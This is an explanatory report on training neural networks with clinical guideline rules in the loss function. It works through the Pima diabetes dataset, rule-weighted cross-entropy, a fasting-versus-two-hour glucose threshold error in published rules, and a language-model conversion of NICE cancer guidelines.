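# Training neural networks with clinical guidelines written into the loss function

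## Guidelines, neural networks and the training loss

A clinical guideline is a document in which a professional society or health authority recommends how doctors should diagnose or treat a condition. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer normally sets using only past patient records. Since about 1990, researchers have looked for ways to make the weights depend on written knowledge as well. One way is to express the knowledge as if-then rules and build them into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The weights then reflect both what happened to the patients and what the guideline would have predicted for them. The best-documented test of this method in medicine uses the records of 768 women and two guideline rules about diabetes.

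### What a guideline contains

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as statements with recommendations "intended to optimize patient care", informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Many guidelines do not meet this standard. The report cites a study that found good and consistent scientific evidence for only 29 percent of the recommendations in practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Guidelines also often do not address patients with several illnesses at once.

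For a programmer, the useful part of a guideline is the decision tree. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) note in *Position* that guidelines usually include such trees, although the whole document may run to hundreds of pages. Each path through a tree is an if-then statement, such as "if these readings are above these limits, then expect this diagnosis or give this treatment." From here on, "guideline rule" means one such statement.

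The trees stay small because people write them for other people to read, and they go out of date because a panel of experts has to convene to change them. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs, so her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines, recommended increasing the diuretic. Short trees handle patients like her badly. The right decision depended on the order of her earlier treatments, which guidelines seldom cover, though one case can't show how often this happens.

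### Why a hospital might turn down the more accurate model

Suppose a guideline is right for 700 of 1,000 patients and a neural network is right for 760. The network is better by the usual measure, accuracy, but its 760 correct answers may cover only 650 of the patients the guideline got right, plus 110 the guideline got wrong. The network would then be wrong for 50 patients for whom the guideline was right.

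*Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) argues that a hospital might find such a network unsuitable despite its higher score, because the hospital may be liable for errors that the old procedure would have avoided, and because the network may base its predictions on accidental associations that contradict established medical knowledge. Both reasons rest on continuity of care, the degree to which people experience separate healthcare events as coherent and consistent over time and across providers. The review *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* traces this definition to Haggerty and colleagues (2003) and distinguishes several kinds of continuity. Guidelines mostly serve management continuity, a consistent approach to one condition that still responds to the patient's changing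 needs. If one clinic uses the network and the next uses the guideline, the same woman may get two different assessments of her risk in the same month.

Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, make the ethical point more strongly, arguing that even a rare error is unacceptable if a known rule could have prevented it. Taken literally, this principle is too strong. Going back to the guideline would rescue the 50 patients but lose the 110, and the principle gives no way to weigh one group against the other.

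The liability argument also needs some care. Kaul and Khurshid, discussing American law, write that guidelines do not bind doctors legally or professionally. Following one may protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not in itself indicate malpractice. So a hospital has a legal reason to prefer errors that following the guideline would also have produced, whether or not patients benefit. Large studies also find that doctors' decisions agree with guidelines only about 55 to 60 percent of the time, so a network that copied the guideline would depart from current practice in many clinics. The argument still gives fairly solid support to a narrower claim, that if two networks are about equally accurate overall, the one that keeps the guideline's correct answers is safer to introduce.

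### From patient values to a probability

The networks in the diabetes studies are small. Each has three layers of units. A unit in the first layer multiplies every patient value (age, blood pressure, body mass index and so on) by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first. The last layer is a single unit that forms one more weighted sum, the score z, and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

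p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

A woman has a body mass index of 34 and a blood glucose of 150 mg/dL two hours after a sugar drink. The guideline treats both values as high risk. For simplicity, suppose that only two units feed the last one, that they output 0.8 and 0.5, and that the last unit has weights 0.5 and −1.0 and a bias of −0.75. Her score is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.85, which gives a predicted probability of diabetes of 0.30, so the network would class her as healthy.

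Training needs a number for how bad that prediction is. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a patient whose record shows diabetes and y = 0 for one whose record does not, the loss on one patient is

L = −[y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where log is the natural logarithm. One of the two products is always zero. If the woman did develop diabetes, her loss is −log(0.30) = 1.20. If she did not, it is −log(0.70) = 0.36. The loss grows without limit as the network becomes confident of the wrong answer: a prediction of 0.01 for a patient with diabetes costs 4.61. Training minimises the average over all patients.

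To reduce the loss, the computer works out how it changes when the score changes. Differentiating the formula with respect to p gives (p − y) / (p(1 − p)). The derivative of the sigmoid with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them, as the chain rule requires, cancels the awkward part:

dL/dz = p − y

This is the gradient on the score, which equals the prediction minus the outcome. If the woman has diabetes, the gradient is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, and her score goes up because training moves against the gradient. If she is healthy, the gradient is +0.30, and her score goes down by a smaller amount because the prediction was already closer to the truth.

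The computer can change the score only by changing the weights, and it changes each one in proportion to p − y times the value that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.5 and a diabetic outcome, the weight on the first unit rises by 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.28, the weight on the second by 0.175 and the bias by 0.35. The new score is −0.19 and the new probability is 0.45, which lowers her loss from 1.20 to 0.79. The weights in earlier layers would change too, but this example keeps them fixed. Training consists of repeating these small corrections many times over all the patients.

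Squared error, the other common loss, gives almost no correction to a network that is confidently wrong. If the loss is half the squared difference, its gradient on the score is (p − y) · p(1 − p), and the extra factor p(1 − p) almost vanishes when p is near 0 or 1. For the diabetic patient with a prediction of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99 with cross-entropy and about −0.01 with squared error.

### A data term and a knowledge term

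The gradient p − y depends on the recorded outcome but not on the guideline. If the woman is recorded as having stayed healthy, training pushes her predicted probability down equally strongly whether she is high risk under the guideline or the guideline has no rule that applies to her. A network trained with only this loss term is a data-only network.

Sirocchi and colleagues, in their review of medical knowledge in machine learning, describe the remedy as a second ingredient. The data term measures the distance between predictions and recorded outcomes. The knowledge term measures how far the predictions contradict what medicine already holds to be true. In the simplest form,

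L(total) = L(data) + λ · L(knowledge)

and the number λ sets how much the second term counts. Most training also adds a penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its examples and has nothing to do with medicine.

The gradients of the data term and the guideline term add, so both terms affect each patient's score. If a woman is high risk under the guideline and her record shows diabetes, both terms push her score up. If her record shows no diabetes, they push in opposite directions, and λ determines which push is stronger. Some versions of the method have no separate guideline term and instead give more weight to the data term for chosen patients.

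The same construction is common outside medicine. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, write a general loss with separate terms for constraints on the inputs, the outputs and the function itself, each with its own multiplier. Monaco, in *Theory-guided Data Science models*, describes a network that predicts lake temperatures, with a loss that penalises predictions that violate the known relation between water temperature and density. The analogy with guidelines is only partial, because that relation holds in every lake but a guideline rule fails for some of the patients it covers, even if it holds for most. Monaco warns that a network forced to follow a theory inherits the theory's gaps, and that extra constraints can make learning harder and weaken the final performance. A term in the loss is a soft constraint, though, so enough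 contrary records can outweigh it. This is useful when the rule is wrong, but a problem when a hospital wants a guarantee that the network will follow the rule.

### Other places for the knowledge, and an old name

Developers can add medical knowledge in four places: the data, the model's structure, the loss and the output. For the data, Sirocchi and colleagues describe generating artificial patients who follow the rules, discarding physiologically impossible records, and replacing raw readings with the ranges doctors use, such as low, normal and high. In the model's structure, the guideline's conditions can become the first branches of a decision tree. At the output, a program can compare each prediction with the guideline and flag or discard those that disagree.

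Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, reviewed 125 cancer studies and sorted them in a similar way, by data preparation, feature engineering, framework design and training. Their main motive for using outside knowledge is to help make up for small samples, rather than continuity of care. Cancer datasets typically cover hundreds of patients and tens of thousands of genes.

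The term "knowledge-based neural network" can confuse readers searching for work on guidelines in the loss, because in the 1990s it meant a network whose structure came from rules. It appears in the title of Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik's *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, and Towell and Shavlik describe their system, KBANN, in full in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. KBANN turns each rule into a unit. For a rule that requires two conditions, it gives each incoming link a weight of 4 and sets a threshold of 6. If both conditions hold, the unit receives 8 − 6 = 2 and outputs 0.88; if only one holds, it receives 4 − 6 = −2 and outputs 0.12. The network therefore gives the same answers as the rules before any training. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero, so that the network can learn what the rules omit, and trains on examples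 in the usual way.

Such a network produces confident outputs from the start, some of them wrong, so Towell and Shavlik replaced squared error with cross-entropy. On two DNA analysis problems, their networks did better on new examples than methods that learned from examples alone. In one of the two, the starting rules had recognised none of the 53 positive examples, so rules that are useless as a classifier can still be a useful starting point. According to Dash and colleagues, KBANN's weakness is that it could refine its starting rules but was poorly suited to finding new ones.

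Knowledge moved gradually from the network's structure into the loss. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, reports Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that training should pull the weights back towards the values the rules gave them. Towell and Shavlik wrote down a penalty of that kind but left it out of their reported experiments. Such a penalty adds knowledge to the loss, but it constrains the weights rather than the predictions. Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, came closer by putting knowledge into the optimisation problem of a support vector machine, as regions of the input space that belong to one class or the other. A pair of thresholds from a guideline defines such a region.

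Sirocchi and colleagues call their diabetes network "knowledge-based" in a different sense from KBANN. Their network has the same layers and kinds of unit as the data-only network they compare it with, and the rules appear only in its loss. This report uses the term in that sense from here on.

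## Turning a guideline into rules a program can check

Before a guideline can be used in the loss, a developer has to rewrite it so that a program can read one patient's record and return an answer. The developer chooses the recommendations, defines every variable, writes the conditions, decides what the program returns when no condition holds, and resolves conflicts between rules. Then, before training, the developer measures how well the rules perform on the data. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to notice later, and the standard diabetes example contains such a mistake.

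### The Pima data

The example uses the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases compiled from a study of the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of diabetes. It covers 768 women aged 21 or over. Each woman took an oral glucose tolerance test, which measures blood glucose two hours after a sugar drink, and her record shows whether she was diagnosed with diabetes within the next five years. About 35 percent were. The eight inputs are two-hour glucose, two-hour insulin, body mass index (BMI), diastolic blood pressure, skin-fold thickness at the triceps, age, number of pregnancies and a score for family history of diabetes.

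Sirocchi and colleagues mention in their review that ethical concerns have emerged about how these data were collected, but they do not describe the concerns. They chose the dataset because researchers use it widely and because earlier papers had already supplied medical knowledge to go with it. In a hospital, the guideline would normally come before the dataset.

The dataset is missing 48.7 percent of the insulin readings, 29.6 percent of the skin-fold readings, 4.6 percent of the blood pressures, 1.4 percent of the BMIs and 0.7 percent of the glucose readings. The two guideline rules use only BMI and glucose, so missing values matter here only for the 11 women with no BMI and the 5 with no glucose reading.

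The file records missing values as zeros, which is dangerous for a rule with an upper limit because a zero always falls under it. A woman with a BMI of "0" and a glucose of 95 meets the conditions "BMI at most 25 and glucose at most 100", so a program would class her as healthy even though nobody recorded her BMI. (A zero in the pregnancies column is a real value.) Sirocchi and colleagues replace the missing values with the median of the column. This removes the impossible values, but the median BMI in this group is about 32, so a woman with no recorded BMI automatically meets the obesity condition. Returning no answer for these women would be safer, and little would be lost because there are at most 16 of them.

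### Choosing the recommendations

A recommendation is usable if the patient record contains the information its conditions refer to and the data needed to test its conclusion. Many recommendations don't meet these requirements. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), the chapter on diagnosis in the American Diabetes Association's standards for 2026, advises doctors to classify people with high blood glucose into appropriate diagnostic categories. The advice is reasonable, but a program can't check it against eight columns of numbers. The association revises its standards every year and gives each recommendation a letter grade for its evidence, so a developer should store the edition and the grade with each rule.

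The diabetes studies use two rules:

- Rule 1: BMI ≥ 30 and glucose ≥ 126 → diabetes
- Rule 2: BMI ≤ 25 and glucose ≤ 100 → healthy

In *Online Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*, Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues (2010) extended the support vector machine method of Fung and colleagues to data that arrive one patient at a time. To test it, they built two rules from statements on a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) web page about the risk of type 2 diabetes. They describe an obese person with high glucose as being at "strong risk", and a person of normal weight with low glucose as unlikely to have the disease.

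NDIC, which was an NIH information service, published the web page *Am I at Risk for Type 2 Diabetes?* for patients. An archived copy from 2009 has a checklist of risk factors and a chart on which obesity starts at a BMI of 30. It has no glucose threshold and no rule that combines glucose with weight, though Kunapuli and colleagues may have used a different version.

Later papers described the rules in increasingly authoritative terms. A year after the first paper, *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs* (Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, 2011) presented them as guidelines provided by the NIH. By 2024, Sirocchi and colleagues were calling them "public health guidelines", and Sirocchi and Montagna's *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare* called them a "diagnostic protocol". The rules have some medical basis, since obesity and high glucose do raise the risk of diabetes.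 But a web page for patients is not a guideline by the Institute of Medicine's definition, which requires a systematic review of the evidence. Anyone who takes rules from a machine learning paper should check that they appear in the original clinical document.

### Unit, time point and population

A number in a guideline means something only together with its unit, the moment of measurement and the people it applies to. Two glucose tests are in common use. One measures fasting glucose, after at least eight hours without food. The other is the two-hour reading after the sugar drink. The American Diabetes Association gives the cut-offs for prediabetes and diabetes, and an older federal page, *Diabetes Risk Factors*, sets the same numbers side by side and adds the normal range:

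| Glucose in mg/dL | Fasting | Two hours after the drink |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | below 100 | below 140 |
| Prediabetes | 100–125 | 140–199 |
| Diabetes | 126 or above | 200 or above |

The two rules use fasting thresholds, 100 and 126, but the glucose column in the Pima data holds two-hour readings. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) even labels the variable G120, for 120 minutes, on the same line as the fasting threshold.

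The mistake makes rule 1 too broad and rule 2 too narrow. The woman from the earlier example, with a BMI of 34 and a two-hour glucose of 150, is in the prediabetes range on the correct scale, so flagging her is reasonable. But rule 1 would also have predicted diabetes if her reading had been 130, which is a normal two-hour value. Rule 2 does not cover a woman with a BMI of 23 and a two-hour glucose of 120, although both values are normal, because 120 is above the rule's limit of 100.

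Replacing 126 with 140, where prediabetes begins, would repair rule 1. Replacing it with 200 would leave the rule applying to nobody, because the highest glucose value in the dataset is 199. That is as expected in a dataset for predicting future diabetes, since a reading of 200 would already point to the disease. The repaired rules would be "BMI ≥ 30 and two-hour glucose ≥ 140" for high risk and "BMI < 25 and two-hour glucose < 140" for low risk. The low-risk rule now also excludes a BMI of exactly 25, which already counts as overweight.

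Even then, the rules would describe risk rather than diagnosis. The association's criteria apply to people who are not pregnant, but the dataset records only past pregnancies, not whether a woman is currently pregnant. A diagnosis also normally needs two abnormal results, but the dataset has only one glucose reading for each woman.

A wrong unit can do more damage than a wrong time point. Many laboratories report glucose in mmol/L, where 126 mg/dL is 7.0. If a developer applied the rules unchanged to such records, no reading would reach 126, so rule 1 would never apply. Every reading would be below 100, so rule 2 would label every woman with a BMI of 25 or less healthy, including those with severe diabetes.

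### Writing the conditions, and leaving room for no opinion

Once the variables are settled, the program is short. For each woman it returns a value r:

r = 1 if BMI ≥ 30 and glucose ≥ 126
r = 0 if BMI ≤ 25 and glucose ≤ 100
r = N/A otherwise

N/A means that the guideline rules give no answer for a patient. Kunapuli and colleagues point out that this is because an if-then statement implies nothing about cases that fail its conditions. A patient is covered if r is 1 or 0, and coverage is the share of covered patients.

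N/A is easy to mistake for "healthy" or "no medical guidance applies". A slim woman with a two-hour glucose of 180 gets N/A because Kunapuli and colleagues made rule 1 require obesity as well as high glucose, but the American Diabetes Association would place her in the prediabetes range whatever her weight.

Hard limits also discard information. A woman with a BMI of 29.9 and a glucose of 190 gets no answer, while a woman with a BMI of 30.0 and a glucose of 126 gets "diabetes". The association notes that the risk is continuous and extends below the lower limit of the prediabetes range. A program needs a cutoff somewhere, but r does not measure how close a patient is to it.

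### When two rules disagree

Rules 1 and 2 can never conflict, since nobody has a BMI that is both at least 30 and at most 25. Longer lists do conflict. For their 2011 paper, Kunapuli and colleagues wrote six further rules for the same data:

1. glucose ≤ 126 → healthy
2. glucose 126 to 140 and BMI ≤ 30 → healthy
3. glucose 126 to 140 and BMI ≥ 30 → diabetes
4. glucose ≥ 140 → diabetes
5. family score ≤ 0.5 and age ≤ 31 → healthy
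6. family score ≥ 0.5 and age ≥ 31 → diabetes

Some of the conflicts come only from how the rules are written. A woman with a glucose of exactly 126 and a BMI of 34 is healthy under the glucose-only rule and diabetic under the rule for obese women. Changing "at most" to "less than" in one rule removes the conflict.

Other conflicts are medical, and changing the inequalities doesn't resolve them. A 25-year-old with a glucose of 150 and a family score of 0.3 is diabetic by her glucose but healthy by her age and family history. A 45-year-old with a glucose of 110 and a family score of 0.7 is healthy by glucose but diabetic by age and family history. The 2011 method can tolerate such contradictions because it treats rules as advice that it can revise during training. A program that has to return a single r for each patient needs a priority order for its rules. A clinician should set that order,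 because it determines which kind of error the program tends to make. Alternatively, the program can return N/A whenever two rules disagree, which lowers coverage but avoids false certainty.

Sirocchi and Montagna combined the two original clinical rules with rules that a decision tree learned from data. If a woman met the conditions of both kinds, the clinical rule applied. This is a sensible default for a hospital that wants continuity with its guideline, but the clinical rule then overrides the learned one even when the clinical rule is wrong.

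### Auditing the rules on the data

The last step before training is to run the rules on the records and count how many women each rule covers and how many predictions are right. The counts below are reconstructed from rates that Sirocchi and Montagna report, so they could be off by about one. One of their tables covers all 768 women and adds up to 268 with diabetes and 500 without. The rules correctly predict diabetes for 56.7 percent of the diabetic women, which is 152. They wrongly predict it for 13.1 percent of the healthy women, which is 65 or 66, and the reported accuracy fits 65. Rule 1 therefore applies to 152 + 65 = 217 women. Together the rules cover 34.5 percent of all the women, or 265, which leaves 48 for rule 2. Sirocchi and Montagna report that the rules never wrongly predict "healthy", so all 48 are healthy.

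| | Women | Diabetes within five years | No diabetes | Share with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 217 | 152 | 65 | 70% |
| Rule 2 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0% |
| No opinion | 503 | 116 | 387 | 23% |
| All | 768 | 268 | 500 | 35% |

Rule 1 picks out women with twice the average risk of diabetes, and rule 2 picks out a group with no cases. But that group has only 48 women. If the true rate of diabetes in such women were 6 percent, a sample that size would still contain no cases about one time in twenty.

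The table also shows how much the rules' accuracy depends on how N/A is counted. The rules are right for 200 of the 768 women, which is 26 percent of all the women and 75 percent of the 265 the rules cover. Sirocchi and Montagna report an accuracy of 76.4 percent because they count every N/A as "healthy", reasoning that doctors would send these women to follow-up and treat them as healthy for the time being. Of the 587 answers this counts as correct, 387 are for women who get no prediction from the rules. The same choice explains why their paper reports both no false negatives and a false negative rate of 43 percent. Rule 2 is never wrong, but 116 diabetic women get no prediction and are therefore counted as healthy.

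An audit should also look at patients near the thresholds, because a group with an average risk of 70 percent may include patients whose risk ranges from very high to ordinary. Sirocchi and Montagna extracted a wider version of rule 1 from a trained network, with glucose above 121.5 and BMI above 29.1. It covers 262 women, of whom 168 became diabetic. Every woman under rule 1 also falls under the wider rule, so subtraction leaves 45 women just outside rule 1, of whom 16, or 36 percent, became diabetic. Sirocchi and Montagna interpret the lower thresholds as a sign that women just below the clinical limits are also at elevated risk. The 36 percent rate gives this only weak support, because it is higher than the 23 percent among all women without a prediction but about average for the whole dataset and half the rate under rule 1.

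Counting is harmless, but a developer who changes a threshold because of the counts is fitting the rules to the data. Such changes should use only the training records, or the later test will make the rules look better than they are.

The audit cannot find the threshold error. A hit rate of 70 percent against a base rate of 35 percent makes the rule look sound, and nothing in the table suggests that 126 is the threshold for a different test. Two-hour glucose predicts diabetes well enough that almost any cutoff in the middle of its range would look useful. A developer can find the error only by comparing the definition of the column with the definition in the guideline. The error matters for training because a network that learns to agree with rule 1 learns something the guideline does not contain, and wrong rules can also make its predictions worse.

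### Letting a language model translate the guideline

Two rules are easy to write by hand, but a full guideline has dozens. Formal languages for clinical rules, such as Arden Syntax and PROforma, have existed since the 1990s, but translating a guideline into any of them takes a lot of manual work. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to convert guidance on the diagnosis and staging of pancreatic and lung cancer. The guidance came from NICE, the British body that issues guidelines for England and Wales.

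The model worked in three steps. It first listed the medical entities in the text, such as diseases, symptoms and procedures. It then defined the relations between them, such as "the patient has" or "offer the patient". Finally, it used these entities and relations to write the rules. One rule is that if the patient has obstructive jaundice, the doctor should offer a particular type of CT scan of the pancreas. Each prompt included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guideline. People can inspect and correct the output of each step before the next one begins.

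The procedure produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original sentence and judged most of them correct. Without examples to follow, the model failed to produce valid programs. With examples but without the separate steps, it did worse on pancreatic cancer. On lung cancer it was slightly more accurate without the steps, but the difference was not statistically significant and it left more recommendations untranslated. The evidence that working in steps gives better results is therefore modest, though it does let a person check the intermediate results.

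The team then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The language model turned each description into a list of facts, and a separate logic program applied the rules to the facts. On average, 89 percent of the resulting recommendations were correct (precision 0.894), but the system made only 77 percent of the recommendations it should have (recall 0.766). The F1 score was 0.825. The 20 patients triggered only about 64 percent of the rules, so more than a third were not tested on any patient.

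The most common translation error was a missing detail in an otherwise plausible rule. For example, the model dropped the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needs surveillance without specifying for what. It also had trouble with sequence. Given a recommendation to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, it consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. It correctly produced no rule for some sentences, such as a recommendation that every cancer alliance have rapid access to a type of scan, because no patient record could satisfy or violate them. The model rarely invented content. In the one case in the pancreatic rules, it replaced a plain CT scan with the specialised pancreatic scan that appears often in the surrounding text.

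The people who wrote the Pima rules made a similar error when they left out the word "fasting". Clinicians who compare a rule with its source sentence would probably catch that omission. They would not notice if someone later applied a correct fasting rule to a column of two-hour readings, because they don't review the column. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the wrong recommendations in the patient test arose when rules were connected to patient data, from missing or superfluous patient facts, and not from the rules themselves.

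Missing facts are also a problem in their system, because the logic program treats anything absent from the record as false. This is fairly safe for a condition such as "has jaundice", since the rule then does not apply, but a patient whom nobody examined will satisfy "does not have jaundice". The team concludes that the system is not ready for clinical use and that a working version must distinguish between absent, unknown and explicitly ruled out. The zeros in the Pima file need the same distinction.

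## Giving more weight to patients the guideline gets right

The simplest way to use the rules in training changes how much each patient counts. Sirocchi and colleagues compare the answer r from the two diabetes rules with the recorded outcome y. If they match, the patient's cross-entropy loss counts 1 + α times. If they differ, or if no rule applies, it counts once:

loss = (1 + α) · L(y, p)  if r = y
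loss = L(y, p)  if r ≠ y or r = N/A

The developer chooses the rule weight α, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary loss of a data-only network. Sirocchi and colleagues set α to 3 in their journal paper, calling the choice arbitrary, and tried values from 0.5 to 4 in their other paper.

Even moderate values of α considerably increase the share of the total weight carried by the 200 or so women for whom the rules are right, to 47 percent at α = 1.5 and 58 percent at α = 3.

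This loss never pulls a prediction towards a rule that the woman's own record contradicts. A healthy woman to whom rule 1 applies still pushes the network towards "healthy", but a diabetic woman with the same readings counts 1 + α times as much.

### One training step for three women

We set α = 1.5 and reuse the small network from the earlier example, with its score of −0.85, predicted probability of 0.30 and step size of 0.5. All three patients start from the same score to isolate the effect of the weight, though real patients would not.

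The first woman has a BMI of 34 and a glucose of 150, and she developed diabetes, as rule 1 predicted. Her gradient is 2.5 × (0.30 − 1) = −1.75. Every weight changes 2.5 times as much as under the ordinary loss, so her score rises to 0.80 and her probability to 0.69 instead of 0.45.

The second woman has the same readings but stayed healthy, so rule 1 was wrong about her and she counts once. The third is slim with a glucose of 180 and developed diabetes, but neither rule covers her, so she also counts once.

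| | Outcome | Rule's answer | Loss | Gradient on the score | Prediction after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI 34, glucose 150 | diabetes | diabetes | 3.01 | −1.75 | 0.69 |
| BMI 34, glucose 150 | healthy | diabetes | 0.36 | +0.30 | 0.24 |
| BMI 23, glucose 180 | diabetes | N/A | 1.20 | −0.70 | 0.45 |

The table treats each woman separately, but a training step averages the gradients over a batch, which was 20 patients in the diabetes studies. The first two women have identical readings, so if their other inputs also match, the network must give them the same probability. Their gradients cancel when 2.5 × (1 − p) = p, or p = 0.71. With the ordinary loss they cancel at 0.50, the actual share of diabetes in this pair.

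### How far the prediction moves

The same calculation works for a group of any size. Suppose that a fraction η of similar patients under rule 1 have the disease and that the network gives them all one prediction p. Their average loss is

−[(1 + α) · η · log(p) + (1 − η) · log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives (1 + α)η / p = (1 − η) / (1 − p), and solving for p gives the best prediction:

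p* = (1 + α)η / (1 + αη)

With α = 0 this is η, so the ordinary loss rewards an honest estimate of the risk. The effect of α is easier to see in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

p* / (1 − p*) = (1 + α) · η / (1 − η)

The weight multiplies the odds by 1 + α, so it adds log(1 + α) to the log-odds, which is the score z that the last unit computes. This raises z by 0.92 when α = 1.5 and by 1.39 when α = 3, whatever the patient's risk.

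| Actual risk η | Best prediction, α = 1.5 | Best prediction, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The 70 percent row matches rule 1 as a whole, since 152 of the 217 women it covers became diabetic. Weighting those 152 at α = 1.5 is like training on a dataset in which each of them appears two and a half times. That dataset would have 380 diabetic women and 65 healthy ones, so the diabetic share would be 380 / 445, or about 0.85.

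### A lower cut-off for some women

Most programs turn a predicted probability into a yes-or-no answer with a cutoff of 0.5. The best prediction p* reaches 0.5 when (1 + α)η = 1 − η, or η = 1 / (2 + α). So a network trained with the rule-weighted loss classifies a woman covered by rule 1 as diabetic once her actual risk η passes 0.29 at α = 1.5, or 0.20 at α = 3.

This is a known result in cost-sensitive learning, the study of decisions in which one kind of mistake costs more than the other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the best cut-off for any pair of costs. If correct answers cost nothing, it is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case. With costs of 1 and 1 + α, that is 1 / (2 + α). The paper also proves how to reweight the training examples to reach a chosen cut-off. For a cut-off of 0.29, each healthy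 example should count 0.4 times, the same ratio as counting each diabetic example 2.5 times.

So α sets how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose it for that reason. Setting α = 3 treats a missed case of diabetes under rule 1 as four times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that knows the cut-off t it wants can set α = 1/t − 2, so a cut-off of 0.25 gives α = 2.

Oddly, the higher weight applies only to covered patients. Missing diabetes in the woman with a BMI of 34 has a weight of 2.5, but missing it in the slim woman with a glucose of 180 has a weight of 1. It is hard to see a medical reason for this difference, since the disease is no milder in the second woman. The case for it has to rest on continuity of care, since the old procedure would have caught the first woman but not the second.

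The shift also changes predictions only where the rule is weak. If a woman under rule 1 has an actual risk above 0.5, an ideal data-only network already classifies her as diabetic. The weight matters for women whose risk lies between 0.29 and 0.5, most of whom stay healthy. Take ten such women with a risk of 40 percent. The data-only network classifies all ten as healthy and is correct for six, while the rule-weighted network classifies all ten as diabetic and is correct for four. The rule-weighted network gains the guideline's four correct predictions but also its six false alarms.

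In the ideal case, then, the rule-weighted loss cannot improve overall accuracy. It can do so only if ordinary training left the network short of the ideal, which is possible with 768 patients. But the more predictable result is more detected cases and more false alarms, and the trained diabetes networks show both.

### Training with weights or moving the cut-off afterwards

If the weight only moves a cut-off, a developer could train a data-only network and then apply a cut-off of 0.29 to women under rule 1 and 0.5 to everyone else. Elkan recommended something close to this in 2001, advising developers to train on the data as they are and then use the estimated probabilities to make the decision. He based his argument on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, whose structure changes little when the balance of the examples changes. Neural networks learn differently, so his argument may not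 hold for them.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the two approaches on neural networks in *Misaligned by Design*. One task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a missed case counting 99 times as much as a false alarm. They trained one set of networks on the weighted loss and another on the ordinary loss, then adjusted the second set's predictions by formula. They scored both sets on the weighted loss, which should have favoured the first set, but the second did better after every pass through the data and in every run. An image-recognition task with a different kind of network gave the same ranking.

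Their explanation is that a heavy weight reduces how much the loss falls when the network learns to tell patients apart. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best prediction is 0.92 for a patient with a 10 percent risk and 0.99 for one with a 50 percent risk. Telling these two patients apart barely lowers the loss, so training does little to separate them.

The diabetes weights are much milder. At α = 1.5 the same two patients should get 0.22 and 0.71, so the network still has plenty to gain from separating them. The X-ray result therefore probably overstates the damage that a rule weight of 1.5 or 3 would do, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison for rule weights. Still, the weighted loss is the method that needs justifying. Its clearest practical advantage is that the finished network needs no rule program when it makes a prediction, whereas using a separate cut-off requires checking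 whether rule 1 covers each woman.

### Rule 2, and women no rule covers

Under rule 2, healthy women count 1 + α times instead, which divides the predicted odds of diabetes by 1 + α. But all 48 women under this rule stayed healthy, so the best prediction for them is 0 with or without the weight. The weight can make the network approach 0 faster, but the data-only networks in Sirocchi and colleagues' experiments already classified all 48 women correctly. Nearly all the effect of the loss in this dataset therefore comes from rule 1.

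Rule 2 could do harm with other data. The Pima sample is too small to rule out that 6 percent of the women the rule covers develop diabetes. If that were the true rate, α = 1.5 would lower their predicted risk to 2.5 percent, and α = 3 would lower it to 1.6 percent. The network would then underestimate the risk for these women, including the few who develop diabetes despite the rule's prediction.

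The loss does not change for the 503 women no rule covers, but their predictions do, because the network uses the same weights for every patient. A small network computes a continuous function of its inputs, so it cannot easily give a woman with a BMI of 30.0 a much higher risk than one with a BMI of 29.9. When training raises the predictions for women just inside rule 1, it tends to raise them for women just outside it too.

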